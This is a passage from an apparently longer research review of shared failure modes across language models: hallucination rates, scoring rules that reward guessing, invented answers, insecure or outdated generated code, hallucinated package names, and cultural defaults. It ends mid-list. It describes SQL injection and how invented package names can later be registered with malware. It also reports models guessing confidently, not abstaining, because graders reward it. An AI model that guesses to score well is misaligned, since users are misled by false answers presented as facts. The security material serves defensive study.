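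A model can hallucinate less and become more accurate at the same time. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%, meaning it hardly ever abstained when it lacked the right answer. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% and was four points more accurate.

None of these scores shows how often two models miss the same fact. Counting the shared misses on these tests would not give a fair estimate either, because both tests favour questions that models find hard. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. There is some evidence that models have different gaps, since the leading models in AA-Omniscience's six subject areas came from three different companies when the test was released.

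When a model misses a question on these tests, it has often seen the fact in training but failed to recall it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a similar test in which Wikipedia must support every answer, so models have probably seen the answers in training. Many of the sources for SimpleQA Verified are encyclopaedias too. One model may recall such a fact when another can't, so an advisor may be able to help.

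Facts that are missing from every corpus are harder to study. When Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified, they removed about 800 questions because publishers of the source pages had opted out of AI crawling by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of those facts may appear on very few other sites. If the publishers block all the major crawlers, every company's data has the same gap, and the benchmark no longer tests for it.

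### Why a model trained on true statements still invents facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a base model, one that has had only pretraining, will produce false statements even if everything in its corpus is true. It builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023).

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the text raises the average penalty. This is also why pretraining pushed the probability of "yes" towards 0.7 in the knuckle-cracking example.

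Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 true statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, the next birthday statement someone writes has about a 20% chance of being about a person whose birthday is not in the corpus.

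A calibrated base model imitates this new text as well as the old, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will belong to people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess these, and one guess in 365 will be right, so about 19.9% of all the birthdays it states will be false.

The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many birthdays are missing. The model does not necessarily get them wrong, and the estimate would be the same even if it memorised all 200.

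The formal result sets a lower limit on the error rate after subtracting allowances for chance. For 1,000 statements, the allowances are so large that the limit does not rule out an error rate of zero. For 100 million statements with the same 20% share, a perfectly calibrated model would almost certainly have an error rate of at least 18%.

The argument assumes that the facts follow no pattern, which is nearly true of birthdays but less true of birthplaces or job titles. It also applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Such a program would not be calibrated in the sense the argument requires, and post-training can make a chatbot more like it.

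The argument explains why models trained on similar text would miss the same birthdays and invent answers at similar rates, but it doesn't imply that they would invent the same birthdays.

### Why assistants still guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

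They propose telling the model how sure it must be to answer. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a mistake, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

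Even a test that counts abstentions separately can reward guessing. SimpleQA Verified ranks models by an F1 score that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. Claude Opus 4 was right on 54% of the questions it attempted, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56%, but its F1 score was 28, compared with Gemini's 56, because it attempted far fewer questions. Guessing on every question it skipped would have raised Claude's score as long as more than about 14% of the guesses were right.

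The incentive to guess is real, but it is harder to show how much of models' guessing it causes. Companies face much the same benchmarks, yet their models decline to answer at very different rates, so other training choices must also affect how often they guess.

### Missing the same fact but inventing different answers

Two models share ignorance when neither has learned a fact. They share an invention only if they also make up the same answer.

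Kalai and colleagues give examples where models lacked a fact but their invented answers didn't match. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The three models gave three different titles, all wrong, and none gave the right year. But all three titles were about algorithms or machine learning, so the models made similar kinds of guesses.

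Whether two guesses match depends on how many plausible answers there are and whether the models favour the same one. If two models choose birthdays evenly at random, they match one time in 365 on average. If each gives 1 January 20% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly, they match about 4% of the time. If each always gives its most likely answer, both give 1 January every time.

When names follow a convention, invented ones have less room to differ. This may help explain why two models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* invented some of the same software package names.

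### Questions about things that do not exist

An outsider can rarely confirm that a model's training data lacked a particular fact. One solution is to ask the model about something that doesn't exist, as Bang and colleagues do with an invented bookshop in Hong Kong. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had already used made-up concepts in *Shared Imagination* to test whether different models invent similar answers.

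Researchers asked 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects, from physics to religion. Each model had to treat its concept as real and mark one of four options as correct. One question asked which event in the sky would herald the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith". The options included an eclipse of twin moons and the rising of a blue comet. All 13 models then answered the questions, with the options in a new order.

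No answer was correct, and random guessing would have matched the writer's choice 25% of the time. When the models answered, they matched it 54% of the time on average, and most often on questions from their own model family.

For half of the 8,840 questions, the writing model first wrote a textbook paragraph about the concept and then based the question on it. The answering models never saw the paragraph, yet they picked the intended option 86% of the time on these questions. If we assume that a model either recognises the intended option or guesses at random, the models recognised 39% of the answers to the standalone questions and 81% of the answers to the paragraph-based ones.

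The writers may have given the answers away, and Zhou and colleagues tested several ways this could happen:

- **Length.** In the paragraph-based questions, the intended option was usually the longest. Always picking the longest would beat chance but fall well short of 86%.
- **Wording.** Four open-weight models rated how likely each option was as a reply to the question, without seeing the other options. Picking the likeliest matched the writer on only about a third of standalone questions and roughly half of the paragraph-based ones.
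- **Order.** Agreement was generally higher when the options stayed in the order in which the writer had listed them. The main results avoid this problem because they use shuffled options.
- **Clues a person could use.** The researchers themselves guessed at 340 questions and did much worse than the models, though only three people took part.

Much of the agreement therefore seems to depend on the models comparing the options, which may also have happened in Liu and colleagues' study of student mistakes.

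The agreement also grew as the writing model produced more text. When a model wrote five questions in a row, the later ones were easier for other models to answer, and longer questions were easier than short ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model's writing becomes more predictable to other models as it goes on, which would help explain the high score on the paragraph-based questions.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for the cause of the agreement in how the models were built. Older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) did little better than chance. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did well, although both are smaller than GPT-NeoX, and they did about as well before post-training as after it. The researchers concluded that neither size nor post-training explains the agreement, and they suggest that it comes from the pretraining corpus.

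That is plausible but unproven. The older models may have been too weak at multiple-choice questions to show any agreement, whatever they had learned. Newer corpora also differ from older ones in several ways, including how much AI-written text they contain. Researchers could test the idea by training equally capable models on separate corpora and seeing whether the agreement falls.

The 54% figure describes models from 2024 and earlier and may differ for current ones. Models that abstain more would answer fewer of these questions but could still agree on the ones they answered. The figure shows that models tend to choose the same answer when given four invented ones, not that two models would independently invent the same Zorban prophecy.

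### What disagreement can reveal

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that several methods for detecting hallucinations compare multiple answers to the same question. If a model gives three different birthdays for one person, at least two are wrong, and the user can tell that it is guessing. But if it gives the same false date every time, the comparison makes the date look reliable.

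A second model helps only if its guesses differ from the first's. Suppose neither an agent nor its advisor has learned someone's birthday, and each guesses a date. If both guess uniformly at random, they will disagree more than 99% of the time. If both give 1 January too often, as in the earlier example, they will still disagree about 96% of the time. The disagreement doesn't reveal the right date, but it is a sign that the agent should look the date up or leave it out.

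A list of options makes the gap much harder to detect. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a model that answered a standalone question disagreed with the writer only 46% of the time, and only 14% of the time when the question was based on a paragraph. An agent that shows its advisor four possible answers, or asks whether its own answer sounds right, may get the same false reassurance. Asking the advisor an open question before revealing any answer should be safer.

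The agent could also ask whether the thing exists. Zhou and colleagues found that models often recognised a paragraph as fictional when asked directly, but were much less likely to choose an answer saying the concept didn't exist when a multiple-choice question offered one. This check can catch an invented faith or law of physics, but not a false birthday for a real person.

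## Which faults do code models copy from public repositories?

Language models learn to program largely from code published on sites such as GitHub. Much of it is insecure or out of date, and some of it refers to other people's software by the wrong name. Models from different companies reproduce these faults. However, ordinary software can check some code automatically, which it can't do for most other text.

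### Insecure patterns

Suppose a shop's website has to look up a customer's email address by name. A programmer can build the database query by joining pieces of text:

```
query = "SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

This works for Smith but fails for O'Brien, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to read the rest as part of the command. The same confusion can let an outsider change what the query does, a weakness called SQL injection. The safe version puts a placeholder in the query and sends the name separately:

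```
cursor.execute("SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Joining text is the obvious way for a beginner to build an SQL query, and it works for most names, so plenty of tutorials and old projects use it. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) argues that models see far more joined queries than safe ones and copy whichever is more frequent. Veracode, which sells software for finding security flaws, gives no count to support this. Its results also don't fit the argument well, because models now avoid SQL injection in 83% of its tasks. If joined queries are more common, something else must outweigh them, perhaps post-training or the many published warnings about SQL injection.

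Some direct evidence suggests that code models copy faults from their training data. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran a scanner on 113,811 Python functions from GitHub, and it flagged about 6% of them. They trained one small model on all the functions and another of the same design on only the unflagged ones. When asked to check whether a user exists in a database, the first model inserted the username directly into the query, while the second used placeholders. But the test had only five requests, and most of the answers were too poor to judge, so Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak. The 6% figure also doesn't show that unsafe queries are rare, since most functions never use a database.

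Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced one unsafe code snippet across the web. The snippet creates a simple file server and can expose private files. It first appeared around 2010 and spread to a Mozilla document, two Stack Overflow pages and several programming courses. Some readers suspected a problem, but nobody demonstrated it, and others insisted that the code was safe. Web browsers hide the flaw, so developers who tested the server in a browser saw nothing wrong. Akhoundali and colleagues confirmed the flaw in 1,756 public projects.

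They then asked several chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Copilot, for a file server of this kind, and 76 of 80 answers contained the flaw. These chatbots are now old, but the case shows how a mistake can become standard practice. Training on those pages would have exposed a model to the snippet many times, often with people vouching for it.

### Are newer models more secure?

In 2021 Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on tasks related to 25 dangerous weaknesses. About 40% of the code it generated was vulnerable, according to *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023).

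Recent tests give similar or higher rates. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* found a security flaw in about 44% of tasks, compared with 45% in its first report. In *Broken by Default* (2026), each of seven models produced vulnerable code for 48–62% of 500 prompts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors.

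These rates apply to tasks that researchers chose because an insecure answer was possible, so everyday code should have fewer flaws. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a rate of about 12% from a study of 7,703 AI-written files on GitHub, but it is unclear whether that rate covers all the files or only those in Python. Studies also use different detection methods.

Veracode's tests are the best guide to progress because the method has stayed the same. Each model completes 80 functions from instructions that don't mention security, and Veracode's scanner checks the results. By July 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tasks, while six of the 11 models on the leaderboard passed 50–53%. Size made little difference, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). Models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 53%, and smaller ones averaged 51%.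 Step-by-step reasoning helped somewhat more. Models that use it averaged 56%, compared with 51% for those that don't. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and other models from the autumn.

The average hides a large difference between weaknesses:

| Weakness | Share of tasks in which models avoided it |
|---|---|
| Outdated encryption methods | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (a web page runs code that a visitor supplied) | 15% |
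| Log injection (a user's input can forge entries in a program's records) | 12% |

These four figures average 49%, while the headline result is 56%, so they probably cover a different set of models, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Veracode's explanation is that a model can avoid the first two weaknesses by choosing the right line of code, but must follow a user's input through the program to avoid the others. Another possible reason is that public code rarely cleans up text before logging it, so models have few examples to copy.

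The results also vary by programming language, from 63% in Python to 30% in Java. Veracode suspects that models have learned from millions of lines of old Java code. That is plausible because the tasks cover the same four weaknesses in every language, but safe code may also be harder to write in Java. Java is the only language with a clear upward trend over the past year.

Different assistants often write code with the same weaknesses. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for office automation scripts. Nine of the 17 types of weakness they identified appeared in code from all three, and 14 appeared in code from at least two. These counts combine all the scripts, so they don't show how often the assistants made the same mistake on the same task.

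### Deprecated functions

A library is a collection of ready-made functions that other programs can use. When its developers replace a function, they usually mark the old one as deprecated, meaning it still works but programmers should stop using it. For example, the machine-learning library PyTorch once had a function, `torch.gels`, for problems such as fitting a line to data. Its developers deprecated it in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. Code from all three periods is still online.

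Old code stays because few people go back to change it. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated uses. Even so, new usage was more common in the paper's own GitHub sample, where 19,103 functions used the replacement and 9,022 used the deprecated version.

Researchers tested whether seven models, the largest of which was GPT-3.5, would use old or new versions of library functions. They removed the line containing the function call from existing code and asked each model to fill it in. When a model chose either version, it chose the old one 25–38% of the time. The rate was 70–90% if the surrounding code was outdated and only 9–18% if it was up to date. So the models mostly matched the code around them, and the overall rate depends heavily on how much old code the researchers included. Models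 had more trouble when the old and new versions appeared in similar code. They chose the old version 50–70% of the time with PyTorch, where many functions had only moved to a new location within the library, compared with less than 20% with NumPy.

Current models do better but still have trouble with library functions that change between versions. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5–10 points lower on functions that had changed than on stable ones. The gap was widest for the most recent versions, and it appeared in models from all four companies tested. Larger Qwen models scored higher overall than smaller ones, but their scores fell just as quickly from older versions to newer ones. Turning on reasoning didn't close the gap either.

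Many projects deliberately stay on an old version of a library, so the newest function is not always the right one. Telling the models which version a project uses made no measurable difference, apparently because they had little version-specific knowledge. Adding a description of what the missing function does raised accuracy by 10–20 points, but some of that gain probably came from making the task clearer rather than from correcting outdated knowledge.

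In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested documentation more directly. They gave 11 older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini, short descriptions of 270 changes to Python libraries. The models adopted the change about 75% of the time, but only 43% of the code that adopted it ran, so about a third of all attempts succeeded. With full documentation, the share of adopting code that ran rose to 66%. Asking the models to check their own work also helped. When a model failed to adopt a change, it used the old function in only 16% of cases. More often, it left out the required function altogether.

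Documentation seems to help least when a model is editing old code. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), a model with retrieved documentation had to update programs for newer libraries. It produced working code 67% of the time, but working code without deprecated functions only 44% of the time. When it wrote new code, the figures were 28% and 24%. Seeing the old program may have made the model more likely to keep the old functions, as in the 2024 completion test.

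Models also specify outdated versions of libraries. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to solve 1,000 programming tasks and state which version of each library to use. When a model named versions, 37–56% of its answers included at least one with a known security flaw. The same small set of risky versions recurred across all the models. In 72–91% of cases, the flaw was public before the model's knowledge cut-off.

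The models' choice of software versions with known security flaws looks like a minority-correct belief. The security warnings were probably in the training data, but a popular version number appears in far more places than the warning about it. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, while supplying version limits from an outside source greatly reduced the number of flaws.

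### Invented package names

Programmers share libraries as packages, which others can download by name from a public registry. Models sometimes refer to packages that don't exist. This is a security risk because someone may later publish a malicious package under the invented name.

In the best-known study of invented package names, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. The models produced 576,000 code samples and invented 205,474 different package names. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the overall rate as 19.7% of recommended packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports that commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%, and that 81% of the invented names each came from only one model.

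That last paper repeated the experiment in April 2026 with five newer models from four companies. The models invented 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and the one open-weight model did no worse than the others. All five invented the same 104 names. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 different names invented, but the paper's counts imply that they make up about 42% of all mentions of invented packages. So the most frequently invented names tend to be shared, although most names come from only a few models.

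Similar naming habits may explain some of the sharing. The paper also suggests that tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, which several models then learn. A Python package's import name can also differ from its registry name. For example, programmers install `scikit-learn` but write `import sklearn`. The researcher's earlier count of shared inventions wrongly included 26 names from correct code of this kind.

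*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* found that about 22% of the names six models used for crates, as Rust's packages are called, were wrong. Nearly half of these wrong names belonged to real modules within a library. A typical example is `thread`, a module in Rust's standard library (`std::thread`) that the models treated as a separate crate.

Of these module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other wrong names. The study calculates the overlap between two models by dividing the number of names that both produced by the number that at least one produced. The average overlap was 0.44 for modules and 0.16 for the rest. If two models each produced 100 wrong names, an overlap of 0.44 would mean that they had about 61 in common, and 0.16 would mean about 28.

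It makes sense that models would share more module errors, because there are only so many real modules to misplace. The exact figures are less certain. Some of these cases may not be errors, since writing `thread` alone is correct if an earlier line has imported the module. Five of the ten most common names, including `tu32` and `thashset`, look like real Rust names with a stray "t" in front, probably because the software that extracted the names misread tab characters. This error would affect every model and make them look more alike.

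Larger models invented no fewer Rust crates than smaller ones, perhaps because the training data contained too little Rust. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), however, larger models had package hallucination rates 18–20 percentage points lower than smaller ones in the same family. Retrieval helped little in the Rust study, where giving three models a list of relevant crates changed their error rates by no more than two points.

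### What compilers, tests and scanners can catch

The main advantage of checking code with ordinary software is that it doesn't rely on what a model learned from the web. If one model invents a package, a second model may accept it too, but a registry lookup will show whether the name is listed.

A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run, and it rejects code that breaks the language's rules or refers to something it can't find. A test runs the program and compares the result with the expected one. A scanner searches the code for known weaknesses, and some scanners also look up each library version in a list of reported flaws. Here is what each can usually catch:

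| Fault | Compiler or installer | Tests | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package that doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it checks the registry |
| Function that a library has removed | Often | Yes, if a test reaches that line | Sometimes |
| Deprecated function that still works | Sometimes gives a warning | Rarely | Only with a rule for that function |
| Database query built by joining text | No | Only with unusual input, such as O'Brien | Usually |
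| Library version with a known flaw | No | Rarely | Yes, if it checks versions |
| Missing permission check | No | Only if someone thought to test it | Rarely |

Some of these checks can give false reassurance. A package may be in the registry and still be the wrong one. Of the 2,282 package names that models invented in April 2026, 25 had become real packages about six months later, and at least one of those contained malware. Tests mostly show whether a program works, not whether it is secure. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), more than 70% of the code that worked correctly still had exploitable flaws.

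The faults most likely to pass all three checks violate requirements that nobody wrote down. Suppose an online shop lets customers view their invoices, but the code doesn't check that an invoice belongs to the person requesting it. The program compiles, and it passes a test in which a customer opens their own invoice. A scanner flags nothing because it has no rule for who may see which invoice. Even a formal proof would cover only the stated requirements.

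An outdated function can also go unnoticed if it still runs. Cipollone and colleagues point out that when a model has no information about a change to a function, it will often use a familiar function that still works, so no error message prompts it to consult the documentation.

Asking the model to write its own tests may not help, because it can overlook the same requirement in both the code and the tests. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents that wrote insecure code were less likely to plan or test for security needs that the task didn't mention. Training agents to do both improved their results, including on types of weakness absent from the training examples.

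### Can one model review another's code?

A second model can help, but a different model is not always a better reviewer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed and revised each other's programs as well as their own. Tests then showed whether each program had improved:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
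| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |

Claude's review gave GPT-5.5 a net gain of 21 programs, but GPT-5.5 gained 15 by reviewing its own work, so most of the benefit came from having a second look. Claude wrote better first drafts than GPT-5.5, whose reviews made them worse overall. An agent in Claude's position should check a weaker advisor's comments before applying them.

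These results measure only whether programs passed their tests, which often miss security flaws. Kahn and Hastings used Anthropic's Claude Code to review the scripts from the other three assistants, and it reported exploitable weaknesses in every script. A model can therefore recognise some faults in other models' code, but the study had no independent list of flaws, so it could not measure how many Claude Code missed.

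The reviewer's instructions probably matter as much as the choice of model. When Akhoundali and colleagues told the chatbots to make their own file servers secure, the number with the flaw fell from 76 to 42 out of 80, so the chatbots had some of the necessary knowledge but hadn't used it. Asking for a secure server from the start left the flaw in 56 of 80. For the invoice page, a general request to find bugs might turn up nothing, while asking who should be able to open each invoice would direct the reviewer to the missing check.

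## Which cultural assumptions do models share?

A model asked to describe a wedding may well put the bride in white. This default fills in a detail the request left open, and it isn't false, since many brides do wear white. But if a user who is going to a wedding in northern India asks what the bride will probably wear, the same assumption gives a wrong answer, because brides there often wear red.

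### When a default becomes a mistake

A default becomes a mistake when the answer is wrong for the person asking and doesn't say whom it applies to. For example, a model asked in Spanish for the national emergency number may answer "911", which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain, where the number is 112. "In Mexico, dial 911" would not help someone in Madrid, but it wouldn't mislead them. If the user has already mentioned Madrid, the model should give 112.

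Testers rarely know where a user lives, so *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models answer information-seeking questions, checks each question for signs of a country, such as a named state or a local tax form. If there are none, an answer that treats American regulators, dollar amounts or licences as standard loses the mark unless it prominently says that the information is American or tells the user to check local rules. This rule penalises the risk of a mistake, so an answer can lose the mark even if the user lives in the United States.

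### Whose rules do models assume?

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models from American and Chinese companies 60 short prompts about law and public services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in both English and Chinese. No prompt named a country. Without further instructions, the models responded to the English prompts by comparing several countries or keeping to general principles at least two-thirds of the time. They did so less often in Chinese, where the American models assumed China's rules in 43% of their answers and the Chinese models in 62%.

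When Wang and Suresh told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers in English assumed American rules and 53.3% of the answers in Chinese assumed China's. In English, models from Chinese companies assumed American rules more often (81%) than models from American companies (70%). A Chinese speaker living in Germany could therefore get China's rules by asking in Chinese and American rules by asking in English. Real users usually give more clues than these prompts did, so the rates may be lower in practice.

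*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman et al., 2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 44 questions in 12 languages. In the languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer, compared with an expected 26%. The expected figure is above zero because countries sometimes share an answer. For instance, Indonesia's drinking age in the dataset is 21, the same as in the United States.

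Many of those responses were still correct, because the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. This happened in 17.5% of all responses. One reply in Korean said that the international phone code depends on location, then listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Mor-Lan and colleagues count this as American bias, but it is close to what Wang and Suresh recommend. The clearest mistakes were the 6.5% of responses in which the model replaced the local answer with the American one. For example, when asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, the model answered 1787.

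Post-training made the American answer more common. It also made models list more answers, and the two increases were closely correlated (0.95). So part of the rise comes from models listing answers for several countries, usually including the United States. Naming the country removes the ambiguity, but models still make some errors. Among the stronger models, American answers made up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes.

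### Whose values do models express?

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, found that models' performance on psychological tasks most resembled that of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The resemblance was weaker for societies less like these, with a correlation of −0.70. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared five OpenAI models with national surveys and found that the models' values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the newer models' answers closer to that country's for 71–81% of countries and territories.

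A model's country of origin seems to make little difference. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire on moral values and survey questions about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable. Both groups of models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced this tendency only slightly. Atari's team found much the same pattern as in their earlier work when they repeated it with newer models and questions in Spanish, according to the technology news site IT Brief.

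Haslett and colleagues compared only two countries, so their models could be closer still to a third. The moral questionnaire also separates Americans and Chinese people poorly. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. But the models' answers were closer to the Americans' by a much larger margin, so the overlap between the populations doesn't explain the whole result.

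Newer models do much better when asked to describe a country's values. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate how adults would answer questions from the World Values Survey. They placed the estimates for 40 countries on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a focus on security to a focus on self-expression.

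| What the prompt named | Average distance from the country's latest survey result |
|---|---|
| No country | 0.49–0.62 |
| The country | 0.15–0.24 |
| The country and the survey year | 0.15–0.23 |

Countries are on average 0.40 from the centre of the map. When the prompt described "a population of adults" without naming a country, the models' answers were less accurate than guessing the centre every time. Naming the country removed more than half of the error.

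This is consistent with the findings of Haslett and colleagues, who asked models for their own views, sometimes in the role of a Chinese person. A model can correctly estimate what people in a country think without answering that way by default. It may also have learned the survey's published results, in which case its estimates would overstate its general knowledge of the country.

The estimates were also out of date. On average, they best matched a survey from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, and adding the year to the prompt didn't correct this. Three of the four models also placed countries too far towards self-expression. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries and territories that the models placed least accurately, so plenty of online text does not guarantee a good estimate.

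### What four models got wrong about writing systems

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, a study of 300 writing systems, examined assumptions that can be wrong everywhere, unlike default assumptions about law or values, which are usually right somewhere. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on ten yes-or-no questions about each script, such as whether it runs from right to left. The models were right 75–82% of the time.

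For each of the ten features, the study calculated how often a model wrongly answered "no" and compared this with how often it would have done so if it had ignored which script the question was about. It then ranked the features by this difference for each model. The models' rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98, and the same calculation for wrong "yes" answers gave correlations of 0.86 to 0.95. These correlations do not compare the models' answers script by script.

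These figures show that the models are biased in the same direction on the same features, but not that they make the same mistakes. Two models could each wrongly call 50 out of 100 scripts religious and look identical on this measure, even if they shared only 25 of those errors. In the study, the correlations between the models' accuracy on individual scripts were only 0.37 to 0.58.

All four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions, or about 6%. If their errors were unrelated and the questions equally hard, this would have happened only five or six times, so the count is evidence that the models share errors.

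Some of the 172 shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In 75 of them, the models answered that people use a script for religion, but the database records no such use. These include the Mongolian and Manchu scripts, where the author accepts that an expert could agree with the models, since scribes used both to copy Buddhist texts. The database also records no diacritics in hiragana, although Japanese writers add two small strokes to the sign for "ka" to make "ga". Without the religion question, 97 shared errors remain and the correlations are still high, averaging 0.87 for wrong "yes" answers and 0.94 for wrong "no" answers.

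The paper attributes these errors to the lasting effects of empires on the written record. However, its statistical test of imperial history measures how many tokens models need to represent text in 45 scripts, not the errors themselves. Limbu, a script from the eastern Himalayas, needs about 32 times as many tokens per character as English. The paper proposes that empires reduced the number of people using some scripts, which led to less text online and so to less efficient tokens.

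The link between scarce text and inefficient tokens is plausible and fits the data well. The evidence for the whole chain is weaker, because the more cautious of two estimates of its effect has a range that includes zero, and the author calls it only suggestive. The study did not test whether imperial history predicts which scripts the models get wrong, so it does not show that empires caused the errors, though the models may well have absorbed outsiders' stereotypes of unfamiliar scripts.

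### How alike are answers to open-ended requests?

A request for a slogan or a metaphor has no single correct answer, so researchers measure how similar different models' responses are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models. They turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between two different models was 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the wording also matched, such as the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used to advertise phone cases.

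Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Two responses to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. This makes a score of 0.8 less remarkable than it seems next to the 0.11 or so for responses to unrelated prompts. Some convergence remains, since pairs of responses in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

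Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. The share was 90.2% in responses from 43 open-weight models in the original study. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so these figures are close to a worst case.

People also often compare time to a river, but neither study measured how often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample of responses from people online but discarded them because they suspected AI had written most of them.

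Changing the prompt reduced repetition somewhat. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the responses that could be sorted by idea. This fell to about 35% with the most effective prompts, such as one telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase. An agent that wants an unusual metaphor should probably ask for one, since asking a second model the ordinary question is likely to produce another common metaphor, such as a river.

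### Elias and the lighthouse

Models also have favourite characters and settings for stories, and these don't seem to come from the web. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, used five simple prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words:

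- the names Elias, Mara and Elara
- the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor
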